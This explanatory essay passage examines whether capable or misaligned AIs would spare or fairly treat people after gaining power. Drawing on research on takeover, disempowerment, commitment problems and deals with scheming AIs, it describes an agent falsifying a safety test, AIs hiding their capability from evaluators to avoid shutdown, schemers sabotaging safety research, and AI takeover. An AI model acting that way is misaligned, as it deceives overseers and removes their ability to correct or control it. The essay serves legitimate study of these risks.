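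In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely misaligned AIs would be to have enough motive to keep people alive. He supposes that the AIs have already taken effectively all power and want to expand industry very fast, which would kill everyone by default. Keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a slight motive to do so. This includes the possibility that someone else, such as aliens they met later, would give them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

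A slight motive to spare people might not be enough if the AIs were in a great hurry, or were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down. They might also never get around to something so unimportant to them. The motive would do little to stop AIs from killing people to win power, which Greenblatt counts as a separate danger. Overall, he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

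One reader who accepted the structure of the argument couldn't put the chance of even a little care above 10–15%. Replacing the 85% with 12% lowers the 70% to about 10%. Nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers. Tests of current models couldn't detect a preference for giving people a billionth of everything, because a billionth of what those models control is practically nothing. Researchers could look for larger amounts of care and see whether they persist as models get more capable, but this would be indirect evidence at best.

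Human survival is also a low standard. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight motive to preserve human life might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

### What care covers and what a rule covers

The sunlight argument works because a superintelligence would be unimaginably rich, but the enzyme agent isn't. Suppose its business is worth $200 million and it owes the technician a $20,000 bonus. If it gave her a billionth of what it has, she would get 20 cents. A millionth would be $200. It would have to give her one ten-thousandth to cover the bonus.

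A rule against breaking promises could protect someone the AI has made a promise to, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the AI likes her or what share of its money she is owed. But a promise-keeping AI might still boil the oceans if it had never promised anyone not to. People can only write rules against dangers they foresee, whereas an AI that cared about people would have a reason to avoid harming them in ways nobody had thought of.

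A promise-keeping rule would not protect the lawyer either, because the agent never promised not to blame her for the safety test it falsified. A rule against lying would stop the agent from accusing her, but the agent might still say nothing while the regulator reached the wrong conclusion. An agent that cared about her would have a reason to speak up, but if its owners would shut it down for confessing, caring slightly would probably not be enough.

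## How long a capable AI would need people

An AI that cared little or not at all about people might still treat them well for as long as it needed them. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, expect it to need them for a long time because of comparative advantage.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the principle in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. The AI is better at both, but it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, whereas the person could make only one. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cat videos. If she makes one and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, she gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a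 video for 10 joules instead of 20.

Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than everyone else at every job. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Smith (2024) gives the example of a venture capitalist who still employs a secretary, despite being the faster typist, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith then applies this to AI, supposing that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI sees the patients and the human doctor has nothing else to do, they produce $1,000 between them. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, they produce $2,200, so she gets the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

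That doesn't show how much she would earn. The example treats the supply of computing power as fixed. Suppose instead that anyone can add enough computing power for another hour of AI doctoring for $5. She does a fifth as much good in an hour as the AI, so nobody has a reason to pay her more than $1 an hour. If food and rent cost her $3 for every hour she works, she can't live on her wage, even though she still has a comparative advantage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that comparative advantage implies some human work will stay valuable, but doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

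Smith replies that cheaper AI also makes society richer. A richer society wants more from AI, so it gives up more each time it uses AI for a job that a person could do. But he accepts that this protects people only if AI faces a limit that they don't. Computing power is such a limit, because human brains don't run on it, but energy isn't, because people need it too. If only energy limited computing power, Smith says it could make "economic sense to starve human beings", because the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford electricity or even food.

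He doubts that this will happen, partly because turning energy into computing power is hard. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expects governments to step in. When he reposted the essay, he complained that many readers thought he had promised good jobs, when he had only argued that they were possible. He also called for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

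Smith also describes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which human workers remain a valuable complement to machines until the machines take over the last task. Wages then collapse, though not to zero. The technician's pay might rise every year until shortly before the robots replaced her, so the raises would not mean that her job was secure.

Comparative advantage also doesn't protect people from theft. In the hamburger example, the AI would rather trade with the person than not, but it would prefer to take her energy, because it could make 500 cat videos with what she uses to make one. Armstrong imagines that she can make 100 videos a day and that the world will last only one day. Trading with her saves the AI 1,000 joules, while seizing her energy would give it a million. If the AI lost only the day's trade by failing, it would do better to attempt the theft whenever its chance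 of success was above one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, apparently without subtracting the lost trade, but both thresholds are very low.

Armstrong says that the AI would hold back if it had the right motives, or if it expected to lose more in the long run by attacking. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have that kind of protection, but it doesn't protect them. Countries are in a different position, because much of what an invader would gain lies in a country's people and infrastructure, and the invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. People are in more danger where their land is worth more than their work, as Yudkowsky suggests it was when Europeans reached America.

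### Horses and ants

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when cars and tractors arrived, but their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Smith says the main problem was that horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and the land and the people had both become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less, he says, because it was getting cheaper.

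People may fare better than horses did when tractors replaced them, because people can learn to use a new machine, own shares in the company that makes it and vote for a tax on it. But it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker, while starting another copy of an AI might take minutes. Once an AI could do a job for less than a person needs to live on, copies of it could quickly fill every vacancy. Shares and votes would still help, but only while somebody enforced the rules that give them value.

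People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that the lack of trade has little to do with ants being weak or useless. Ants could do useful work that people mostly can't force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or checking whether the foundations of a house are rotting.

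She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and that they might work for $5 a day. She calculates from how fast meat ants strip a small carcass that a colony can carry about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Nobody makes this deal because nobody can explain it to the ants, whereas an AI could talk to us. The ants might also be unable to remember what they had agreed to.

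Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She only denies that this must happen by the time AIs become very powerful. Horses are a useful check on her argument, because people could tell them what to do and got rid of most of them anyway. Communication makes a deal possible, but the weaker side still needs something to offer.

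Even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. Grace counts it as a productive trade if the ants leave the house and nobody kills them. Both sides do better than in a fight, though the ants would have done better still if nobody had built a house there.

### When exchange stops protecting people

Mohseni (2026) builds a model around this difference in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and he counts people as benefiting only if they end up better off than they were before AI. But bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if it failed, and a powerful AI could make that very bad.

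In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. These are the other quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability: how much it achieves toward its goal with each unit of resources |
| θ | Its independence: the fraction of that productivity it keeps without people's help |
| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going |
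| x_h | The share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI |
| α | The AI's care for people, from 0 for none to 1 for caring about nothing else |
| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

Take an AI that doesn't care about people, so that α = 0. Without them, it has all the resources but only part of its productivity, and it produces θκ. If it gives people a share x of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Giving them less than x̄ would be pointless, because it would lose resources without getting their help. It therefore gains from working with people only if

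κ(1 − x) > θκ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ

People gain only if x is greater than x_h. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where max means the larger of the two. Capability cancels out, so an AI can become a thousand times more capable without ending the exchange, as long as it still needs people just as much.

To find x_h, Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are for them. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.632. If AI makes resources four times as productive for them, they can reach the same welfare with a quarter of the total, so x_h = 0.25. If x̄ is no larger than x_h, exchange can't keep people as well off as before once θ reaches 0.75.

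Suppose κ = 10 and θ = 0.6. Alone, the AI produces 6. If it gives people 30% of the resources, it produces 7, and their welfare rises to about 0.70. But at θ = 0.8, the AI produces 8 alone and only 7.5 if it gives people the quarter they need. It would never give them more than 20%, which would leave their welfare at about 0.55. With κ = 1,000, it would produce 800 alone and 750 if it gave people a quarter, so it would make the same choice.

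The formula also gives some grounds for hope. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive for people, x_h would fall to 0.01, and if x̄ were equally small, the exchange could last until θ = 0.99. It can't last at θ = 1, because everything people keep is then a loss to the AI.

People can also lose out well before the limit. In one path Mohseni works through, a beneficial exchange is possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their old level of welfare when θ is only about 0.34. By then the AI has gained enough bargaining power, perhaps from patience or from acting faster, to keep most of the gains. In the extreme case, it gives people only what keeps them working or what they would get if bargaining failed, whichever is higher. If failed bargaining would leave them with half their former welfare, they may end up with that half even when the AI can't produce anything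 without them.

The damage people could do might still deter an AI that no longer needed them. Adding γ, the share of the AI's potential output that people can destroy, changes the requirement to x_h < 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 1 and x_h = 0.25, people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of that output. If they can destroy 3 units, γ is 0.3 for an AI that can produce 10, which is enough, but only 0.03 for one that can produce 100. Mohseni doesn't call this kind of peace a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

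### Replacing exchange with care

Once people have nothing to offer and can't impose any cost, Mohseni finds that only the AI's care can keep them as well off as before. The AI in his model weighs its own output by 1 − α and people's welfare by α. Giving people the share x_h costs it κx_h of output and gives them 0.632 of welfare. It will do this only if α is at least

κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.632)

With x_h = 0.25, the required α is about 0.80 when κ = 10 and about 0.98 when κ = 100.

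These values depend on the units. Counting people's welfare before AI as 6.32 instead of 0.632 would lower the required care at κ = 100 from 0.98 to 0.80. Mohseni therefore relies only on the trend that, for any fixed choice of units, the required care approaches 1 as the AI gets more capable.

The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would get from that unit. Without that growth, the required care may not rise. If κ rises from 10 to 100 but people's resources also become ten times as productive, x_h falls from 0.25 to 0.025 and the required care stays at 0.80. Mohseni accepts that the premise may be false, but he argues in its favour that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended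 goal could use any amount.

Christiano's case for slight care takes the opposite view of this premise. An AI that valued its billionth star as much as its first would be reluctant to leave people even a little sunlight, however much it owned. An AI that already had nearly everything it wanted would hardly notice the loss, so slight care might be enough. Christiano also asked only whether people would survive, which takes far less than keeping them as well off as before.

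Some people want to be able to correct an AI that goes wrong, as well as to have food and comfort. Mohseni shows that even an AI with modest goals may need to care about people considerably to let them keep that ability. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it loses by letting them keep control.

### Needing people without needing any one of them

The enzyme agent may depend completely on laboratory work without depending on its current technician. Suppose the next experiment is worth $1 million to the agent, and two technicians would each do it for as little as $40,000. If one asks for $100,000, the other can ask for $90,000 and get the job. They keep undercutting each other until the price is about $40,000, and neither gets any of the extra value.

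Mohseni proves a version of this for groups of people. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the product. The groups could avoid this by bargaining together, as a union does. Yudkowsky gives a simpler example, in which someone hopes to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if the Oreo were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

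Competition among AIs can help people. If several AIs want people's help, they may bid up the share they offer, but Mohseni shows that they won't bid above 1 − θ, and this limit falls to zero as they stop needing help.

People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere are in a much better position. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of chips. This group needs no care from the AI until θ passes about 0.92, while everyone else already needs α to be 0.81 at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails. When he gives everyone else the same position as the chip owners, they need no care at θ = 0.5 either. A government might control chips to keep AI in check, but that would protect the rest of the population only if the government looked after them.

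### Objections to the model

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mohseni argues that such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Domesticated animals survive on terms their owners set, and people who hope to remain partners of AI don't want to live like that.

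Barnett objects that an AI that doesn't need people has little reason to bother them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had before if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching it. But the AI could make people poorer without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and electricity, as in Smith's example.

The property rights and courts that Salib and Goldstein favour could protect people while the AI gained from trading with them or stood to lose by breaking the law. After that, Mohseni says, something else would have to enforce the law. That might be another AI, whose values would then matter, or a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

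His argument that people will lose their leverage is weaker than his account of what follows if they do. He assumes that AIs will become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable, but the mathematics doesn't show this. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI might never stop needing people.

### How dependent AI is now

Nobody has measured θ for the real world, but it is clearly low. People mine the metals, run the chip factories and power stations, and replace the parts that fail in data centres. If they all stopped, today's AI systems would soon stop too. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

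An AI planning to manage without people wouldn't need to reproduce the whole economy. It wouldn't need farms or hospitals, and it might accept slower and cruder ways of making chips than companies that compete on price would. It is hard to say how few robots could run such a system and build more robots, so estimates of how long people will be needed are very uncertain.

In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that AI agents were still largely unable to act in the physical world. They can hire people to act for them through a website called RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* explains that an agent can search the site for workers, book them and pay them from its own digital wallet. Most of the jobs are quite simple, such as collecting packages, attending meetings or taking photographs. According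 to Semafor, the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour.

RentAHuman, a platform that lets AI agents pay people for work, is limited evidence that AI needs human help. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke, but one that pointed to a real limit of AI. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing there. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the jobs and found that 99, about a third, came through channels meant for software. Even in those cases, a person may have told the program what to post.

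If the figures are roughly right, the site is also a good example of interchangeable suppliers. An agent may need a person to count pigeons, but it can easily replace any particular one. The startup investor Y Combinator's page about the company, *RentAHuman*, repeats the founder's claim of 500,000 users within two weeks. If most of them were looking for work, there were about 45 people for every job ad.

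An agent can also stop needing one kind of help long before another. Robots may take over the technician's experiments while the law still requires a human lawyer to sign the permits. The agent would then have a reason to keep the lawyer's goodwill, but that reason depends on a rule people could change. The owners might lobby for that change themselves if they wanted to save money.

### Losing people's influence without a plot

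*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments could stop serving people even if no AI ever schemed against anyone. People influence these institutions openly by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also serve people because they need them to function. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

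In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending in the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AIs did the work, that money would go elsewhere by default. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to a rival that let AIs decide, so even owners who liked their staff would feel pressure to replace them, and perhaps eventually to hand over their own decisions too.

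Governments would face a similar pressure. They rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which tends to depend less on its citizens' consent because it can pay the army and other important supporters without taxing everyone else. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated security forces wouldn't face that risk.

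The comparison with oil states gives some reason for worry, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Countries that set up strong protections while they still needed their citizens might keep those protections afterwards.

Smith relies on governments to protect people from an AI industry that would take all the energy, since he thinks societies don't usually let most of their members starve. He also gives examples of markets sending resources away from people who live nearby, such as farming companies using most of the Colorado River's water while local households sometimes run short. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments have protected their citizens partly out of need for them. If the state paid everyone an income from a tax on AI, people would be better off, but they would depend on the state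 much more than it depended on them.

Training each AI to do what its user wants wouldn't solve this. The enzyme agent could follow every instruction, and its owners could still tell it to end the technician's job because a competitor had already done the same. Mohseni's model covers this case if we take the second party to be the people who control the AI and α to be how much they care about everyone else.

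Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might grow richer through investments or government payments while AIs made more and more of the decisions. In the absolute case, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food even as the economy grew. People could easily mistake the early stages of disempowerment for success, because their income might keep rising after they had lost the power to protect that income.

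## Whether promises and reputation hold after power shifts

People who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to ask for promises first. The technician might agree to train the robots if the agent promises her a pension, and a whole society might agree to automate its economy on similar terms. But the AI would have to keep its promises when it had nothing more to gain from the people it had made them to.

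### What keeps selfish partners honest

Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Selfish players who meet only once will betray each other, like the two sides in Salib and Goldstein's first table. If they expect to meet again, each can reward cooperation and stop cooperating after a betrayal.

Cooperation based on repeated dealings breaks down when both sides know which round is the last. Each expects betrayal in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. This would also happen in Salib and Goldstein's series of deals. In experiments, however, people often cooperate until close to a known end, so the argument fits perfectly calculating players better than it fits people. A capable AI might be closer to such players.

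Without a known last round, cooperation can survive if the players care enough about the future. Suppose that a player never cooperates again after being cheated. Let T be the payoff from betraying a partner who cooperates, R the payoff per round while both cooperate, and P the payoff per round once relations have broken down. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, which is lower if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Cooperating indefinitely is worth R ÷ (1 − δ), and betraying now is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

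δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose an AI and a person play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. If the person never cooperates again after a betrayal, the AI gains 2 at once by betraying them and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good for the AI if it values each round at least half as much as the one before (a discount factor δ of at least 0.5), so even a fairly impatient AI will cooperate.

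Suppose the AI has learned to do most of what people did for it, and P has risen to 2.8. If it betrays them, it still gains 2 at once but loses only 0.2 in each later round, so the threshold rises to about 0.91. At P = 3, the AI does as well alone as it did with people. No amount of patience is then enough to prevent betrayal, because the AI gains 2 now and loses nothing later.

Cooperation can therefore end even if both sides are as patient as ever and people need the AI as much as before. Small risks also matter more as P rises. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round for some unrelated reason, even a perfectly patient AI has a δ of only 0.9, which is too low to sustain cooperation once P reaches 2.8.

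A court could help by taking away most of what the AI gains by cheating. If this cut T to 3.2, the threshold at P = 2.8 would fall back to 0.5. At P = 3, the court would have to take away the whole gain, and it would need the power to collect.

### The commitment problem

A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to insist on better ones. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Goldstein applies their reasoning to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026).

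Suppose people and an AI must divide resources worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the war destroys a fifth of the resources in both years, and the winner takes the remaining 160. People have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 5% chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 128 to people on average and 32 to the AI.

To keep the peace, the AI could give people all 100 this year. But next year it would need to offer them only 4, since that is all they could expect to get by fighting then. The total of 104 is less than the 128 they expect from attacking now, so they attack. If the AI could bind itself to give them 30 next year, they would get 130 and the AI would keep 70, and both would prefer this to war. They fight because the AI has no way to commit to giving them the 30.

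Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad with AI. Developers can make AIs more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up the improvement of other AIs. Sudden jumps worry him most, because rational parties may be able to keep renegotiating through a gradual change. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state striking before a rival grew stronger. However, the United States overtook Britain without a war between them, and Goldstein notes that a rising power may be content with its existing terms if it benefits from trade.

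Some bargains would themselves shift power. Agreeing to let people keep an off switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and agreeing to let the AI improve itself would weaken the people. Compromise is hard because even a limited right to improve itself would give the AI somewhat more power.

Goldstein also doubts that people and AIs could limit a conflict by answering each other's moves in kind. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so people might have no equivalent threat to make. He suggests giving AIs a territory, possibly Antarctica, and capping the growth of their capabilities. A cap would address the commitment problem directly, but somebody would have to enforce it on every developer.

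He limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. An AI that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain.

### Stopping a change that could have helped both sides

People could also act early without fighting, by refusing to build the stronger AI. In Mohseni's model, people strike a bargain with an AI that still needs them, then choose whether to halt the transition to a more capable and independent one. The first bargain stands if they halt the transition, but if they continue, they must bargain again when the AI is stronger.

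In one of his examples, the AI gives people's welfare a weight of 0.8, where 1 would mean caring about nothing else. People start with all the resources and a welfare of 0.95. Later, the AI makes resources more than three times as productive for them, so 30% of the resources would keep them as well off as before and leave 70% for the AI. But if the AI no longer needs them and holds all the bargaining power, their welfare falls to about 0.13. People foresee this and halt, so both sides lose what they could have gained.

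Making an AI care more about people doesn't always help. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and counted the cases in which people would halt a transition that could have benefited both sides. They halted it in 65% of cases when the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% when its level of care was 0.8. An AI that cares gives people a better deal while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting the transition continue. The problem disappeared only when the level of care rose above about 0.995. These percentages depend on the values he chose and don't measure how likely such cases are in reality.

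If the AI could commit itself to sharing later, people would halt only when no available share would benefit both sides. Any commitment device would have to bind an AI that may become clever enough to get around it. The terms would also depend on how strong each side was when they agreed, so Mohseni thinks people should build such devices while they can still halt.

The model assumes that people can act together. If one company stopped because it distrusted the later terms, a competitor might carry on, and the first company would then have given up its gains without protecting anyone.

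### Why a well-meaning AI might hide its ability

To halt in time, people need to know how capable the AI has become. Suppose the owners of the enzyme business say they will shut down any agent that could run it without them. The agent then has a reason to look less capable than it is, even if it would have treated everyone well.

Mohseni shows that a capable AI will hide its ability if it loses less by hiding than (1 − η)V, where V is what it gains by continuing to operate and η is the chance that evaluators catch it. If V is 10, the AI will hide when doing so loses it less than 6 if evaluators catch 40% of attempts, but less than 1 if they catch 90%. An AI that cares about people has even more reason to hide if it expects to do them good. Owners who caught an AI hiding its ability therefore could not tell from that whether it was misaligned.

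The result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common, because people would otherwise stop trusting low scores. It also assumes that the AI will deceive its evaluators whenever this benefits it. An agent that refused to lie to them would show what it could do and accept being shut down. Mohseni recommends that people not decide whether to shut down an AI based on its capability alone. For instance, they could promise a capable agent something better than being shut down, provided it had reason to believe them.

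### Reputation with later people and other AIs

An AI that no longer needs one helper may still want others to trust it. The enzyme agent might pay its technician because the next one will ask how it treated her. Later employees and customers would enforce the promise by refusing to deal with an agent that had broken its word. Their refusal would matter less as the agent came to need people less.

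Other AIs could replace people as enforcers, but they would have to find out about the betrayal and take it as a sign that the agent might cheat them too, and they might not. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* observes that people could respect each other's property and still take an AI's, because the distinction between people and AIs is an obvious limit on whose property to respect. AIs could make the same distinction, so an AI that cheated every human it dealt with could still have an excellent reputation among other AIs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation among AI agents could come at the expense of people who are less able to use the same tools.

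Mohseni also models AIs that police each other. Suppose that aligned AIs leave people 10% of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 40% of the misaligned AIs and take half of their resources, misaligned AIs lose 20% on average, more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population and only the aligned ones enforce the rules, they catch fewer as misaligned AIs spread. With these numbers, misaligned AIs take over once they exceed half the population. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside that population, which may be hard to find once people can no longer do the monitoring.

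### Deals with an AI that is still weak

Some researchers want to bargain with misaligned AIs before the AIs have much chance of winning a conflict. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) uses "schemer" for an AI that pretends to cooperate while working against its developers. It considers schemers that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect more capable models, possibly with different goals, to replace them. A company could offer to pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

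The company would pay by donating money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay there until people had better tools for understanding the AI's motives. They would then use stored records to check whether it had kept its side of the deal.

The timing of a deal matters because an AI needs a larger offer as its chance of taking control rises. Suppose control of the future is worth 1,000 to the AI and it has a 1% chance of getting it, so trying is worth 10. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, any offer above 20 is better than trying. If its chance of success rises to 30%, the offer has to exceed 600. Redwood Research accepts that powerful AIs with very large ambitions might ignore any deal.

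Courts could hold the trustees to their duties, and later investigators would decide whether the AI had earned its money. Both depend on people still being in charge, which gives the AI a reason to help keep them there. The AI could instead help a stronger successor and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet, and that model might give it nothing. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward you, which has had mixed results.

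The deal also doesn't bind the successor. If it protects people, it does so mainly by giving them evidence and help before a more dangerous model arrives. They might have very little time to use either. *A taxonomy of barriers* points out that if AI improves in sudden jumps, a company might go almost directly from not needing a deal to having nothing large enough to offer.

The AI would also have to trust people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that this is difficult because AIs are in a very weak position to know what is true. Developers can give an AI false information or stage a fake offer to see whether it confesses. Even if they put real money in an account and gave the AI the password, the AI would have no legal right to own it and could easily lose it. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours quick, irreversible payments in exchange for things people can check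 immediately. People may be able to check evidence of misalignment that quickly, but they usually can't do the same with a promise not to seize power.

Researchers have tried at least one real deal with an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to them if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In one version they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money had no more effect on its behaviour than letting it take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This is some evidence that a model will use an honest way to object if it has one, but it doesn't show whether a model would keep a promise after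 gaining power, since Claude never gained any.

Transformer also raises the possibility that paying for evidence of scheming could encourage more of it, since an AI might scheme in order to sell the evidence. Salib objects that an AI that confesses gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use, so confessing could be a bad bargain for the AI even if they pay.

Other early agreements would work more like insurance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For example, two parties with an even chance of ending up in power might agree that the winner will leave the loser a fifth of everything. Once one of them has won, it would have no selfish reason to sign such a deal or to honour the one it already signed.

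Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The loser has no reason to accept the result instead of fighting, unless something already binds it. Forethought suggests preparing institutions committed to honouring deals and AI tools for arbitration. Those institutions would need power over whichever side became stronger, or that side would have to care about their verdict.

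### Law and contracts that enforce themselves

Courts and police enforce most promises between strangers today. They could also enforce the contracts that Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to make, but only while they can still impose serious losses on an AI. If the enzyme agent can move its money and its own software beyond a court's reach, the technician may win her case but collect nothing.

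Software can enforce some promises without a court. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents negotiate contracts before they move or trade. In some versions, a program carries out the agreed terms automatically, while in another, the contract is in ordinary language and a judge decides what it requires. The program helps the weaker party because enforcement doesn't depend on someone later deciding that a breach is worth punishing. The technician could ask for a program that pays her bonus when the enzyme passes its test, but she would need to be sure that the agent couldn't rewrite the program or falsify the test result.

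AIs might also bind themselves by handing a task to another program whose instructions outsiders can inspect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes AIs that commit to cooperating only with others that have made the same commitment. This could solve the prisoner's dilemma between two AIs that can read each other's code. But people may be unable to understand the code of a much more capable AI, so they might have to ask another AI whether the promise was real and trust its answer.

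*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make binding promises "dual-use" because it can also enable extortion. An AI that can commit to paying the technician can also commit to ruining her unless she works for less. She might then give in to a threat she would otherwise have dismissed as a bluff.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The remaining possibility is an AI that keeps its word even when no one can force it to. Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who can tell whether the traveller is sincere offers to take him to town if he will pay once they arrive. A purely selfish traveller would gain nothing by paying once he was in town. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind, so the traveller would have done better to be someone who pays.

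In the first year, the enzyme agent is like the traveller and the investor is like the driver. The investor will fund the project only if he thinks the agent will share the profits later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* distinguishes what is best before the other side has acted from what is best afterwards. In the first year, the agent's best policy is to promise to share and mean it, although sharing the profits in the fourth year brings it no further benefit.

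The driver doesn't need to be a perfect judge of character. Suppose the ride is worth 1,000 to the traveller, the payment is 100, and the driver judges him correctly with probability r. A traveller who would pay gets 900r on average, and one who wouldn't gets 1,000(1 − r), so the first does better when r is above about 0.53. If the payment were 800, r would have to be above about 0.83, because the driver must judge more accurately as the promised payment rises.

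Decision theorists disagree about what the traveller should do once he reaches town. Under causal decision theory, he should consider only what his choice will cause from then on, so he keeps the money. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, he should decide in the way that gives the best results when others can predict how he decides, so he pays. An AI that reasoned like this might pay the investor even if it controlled every court and bank account.

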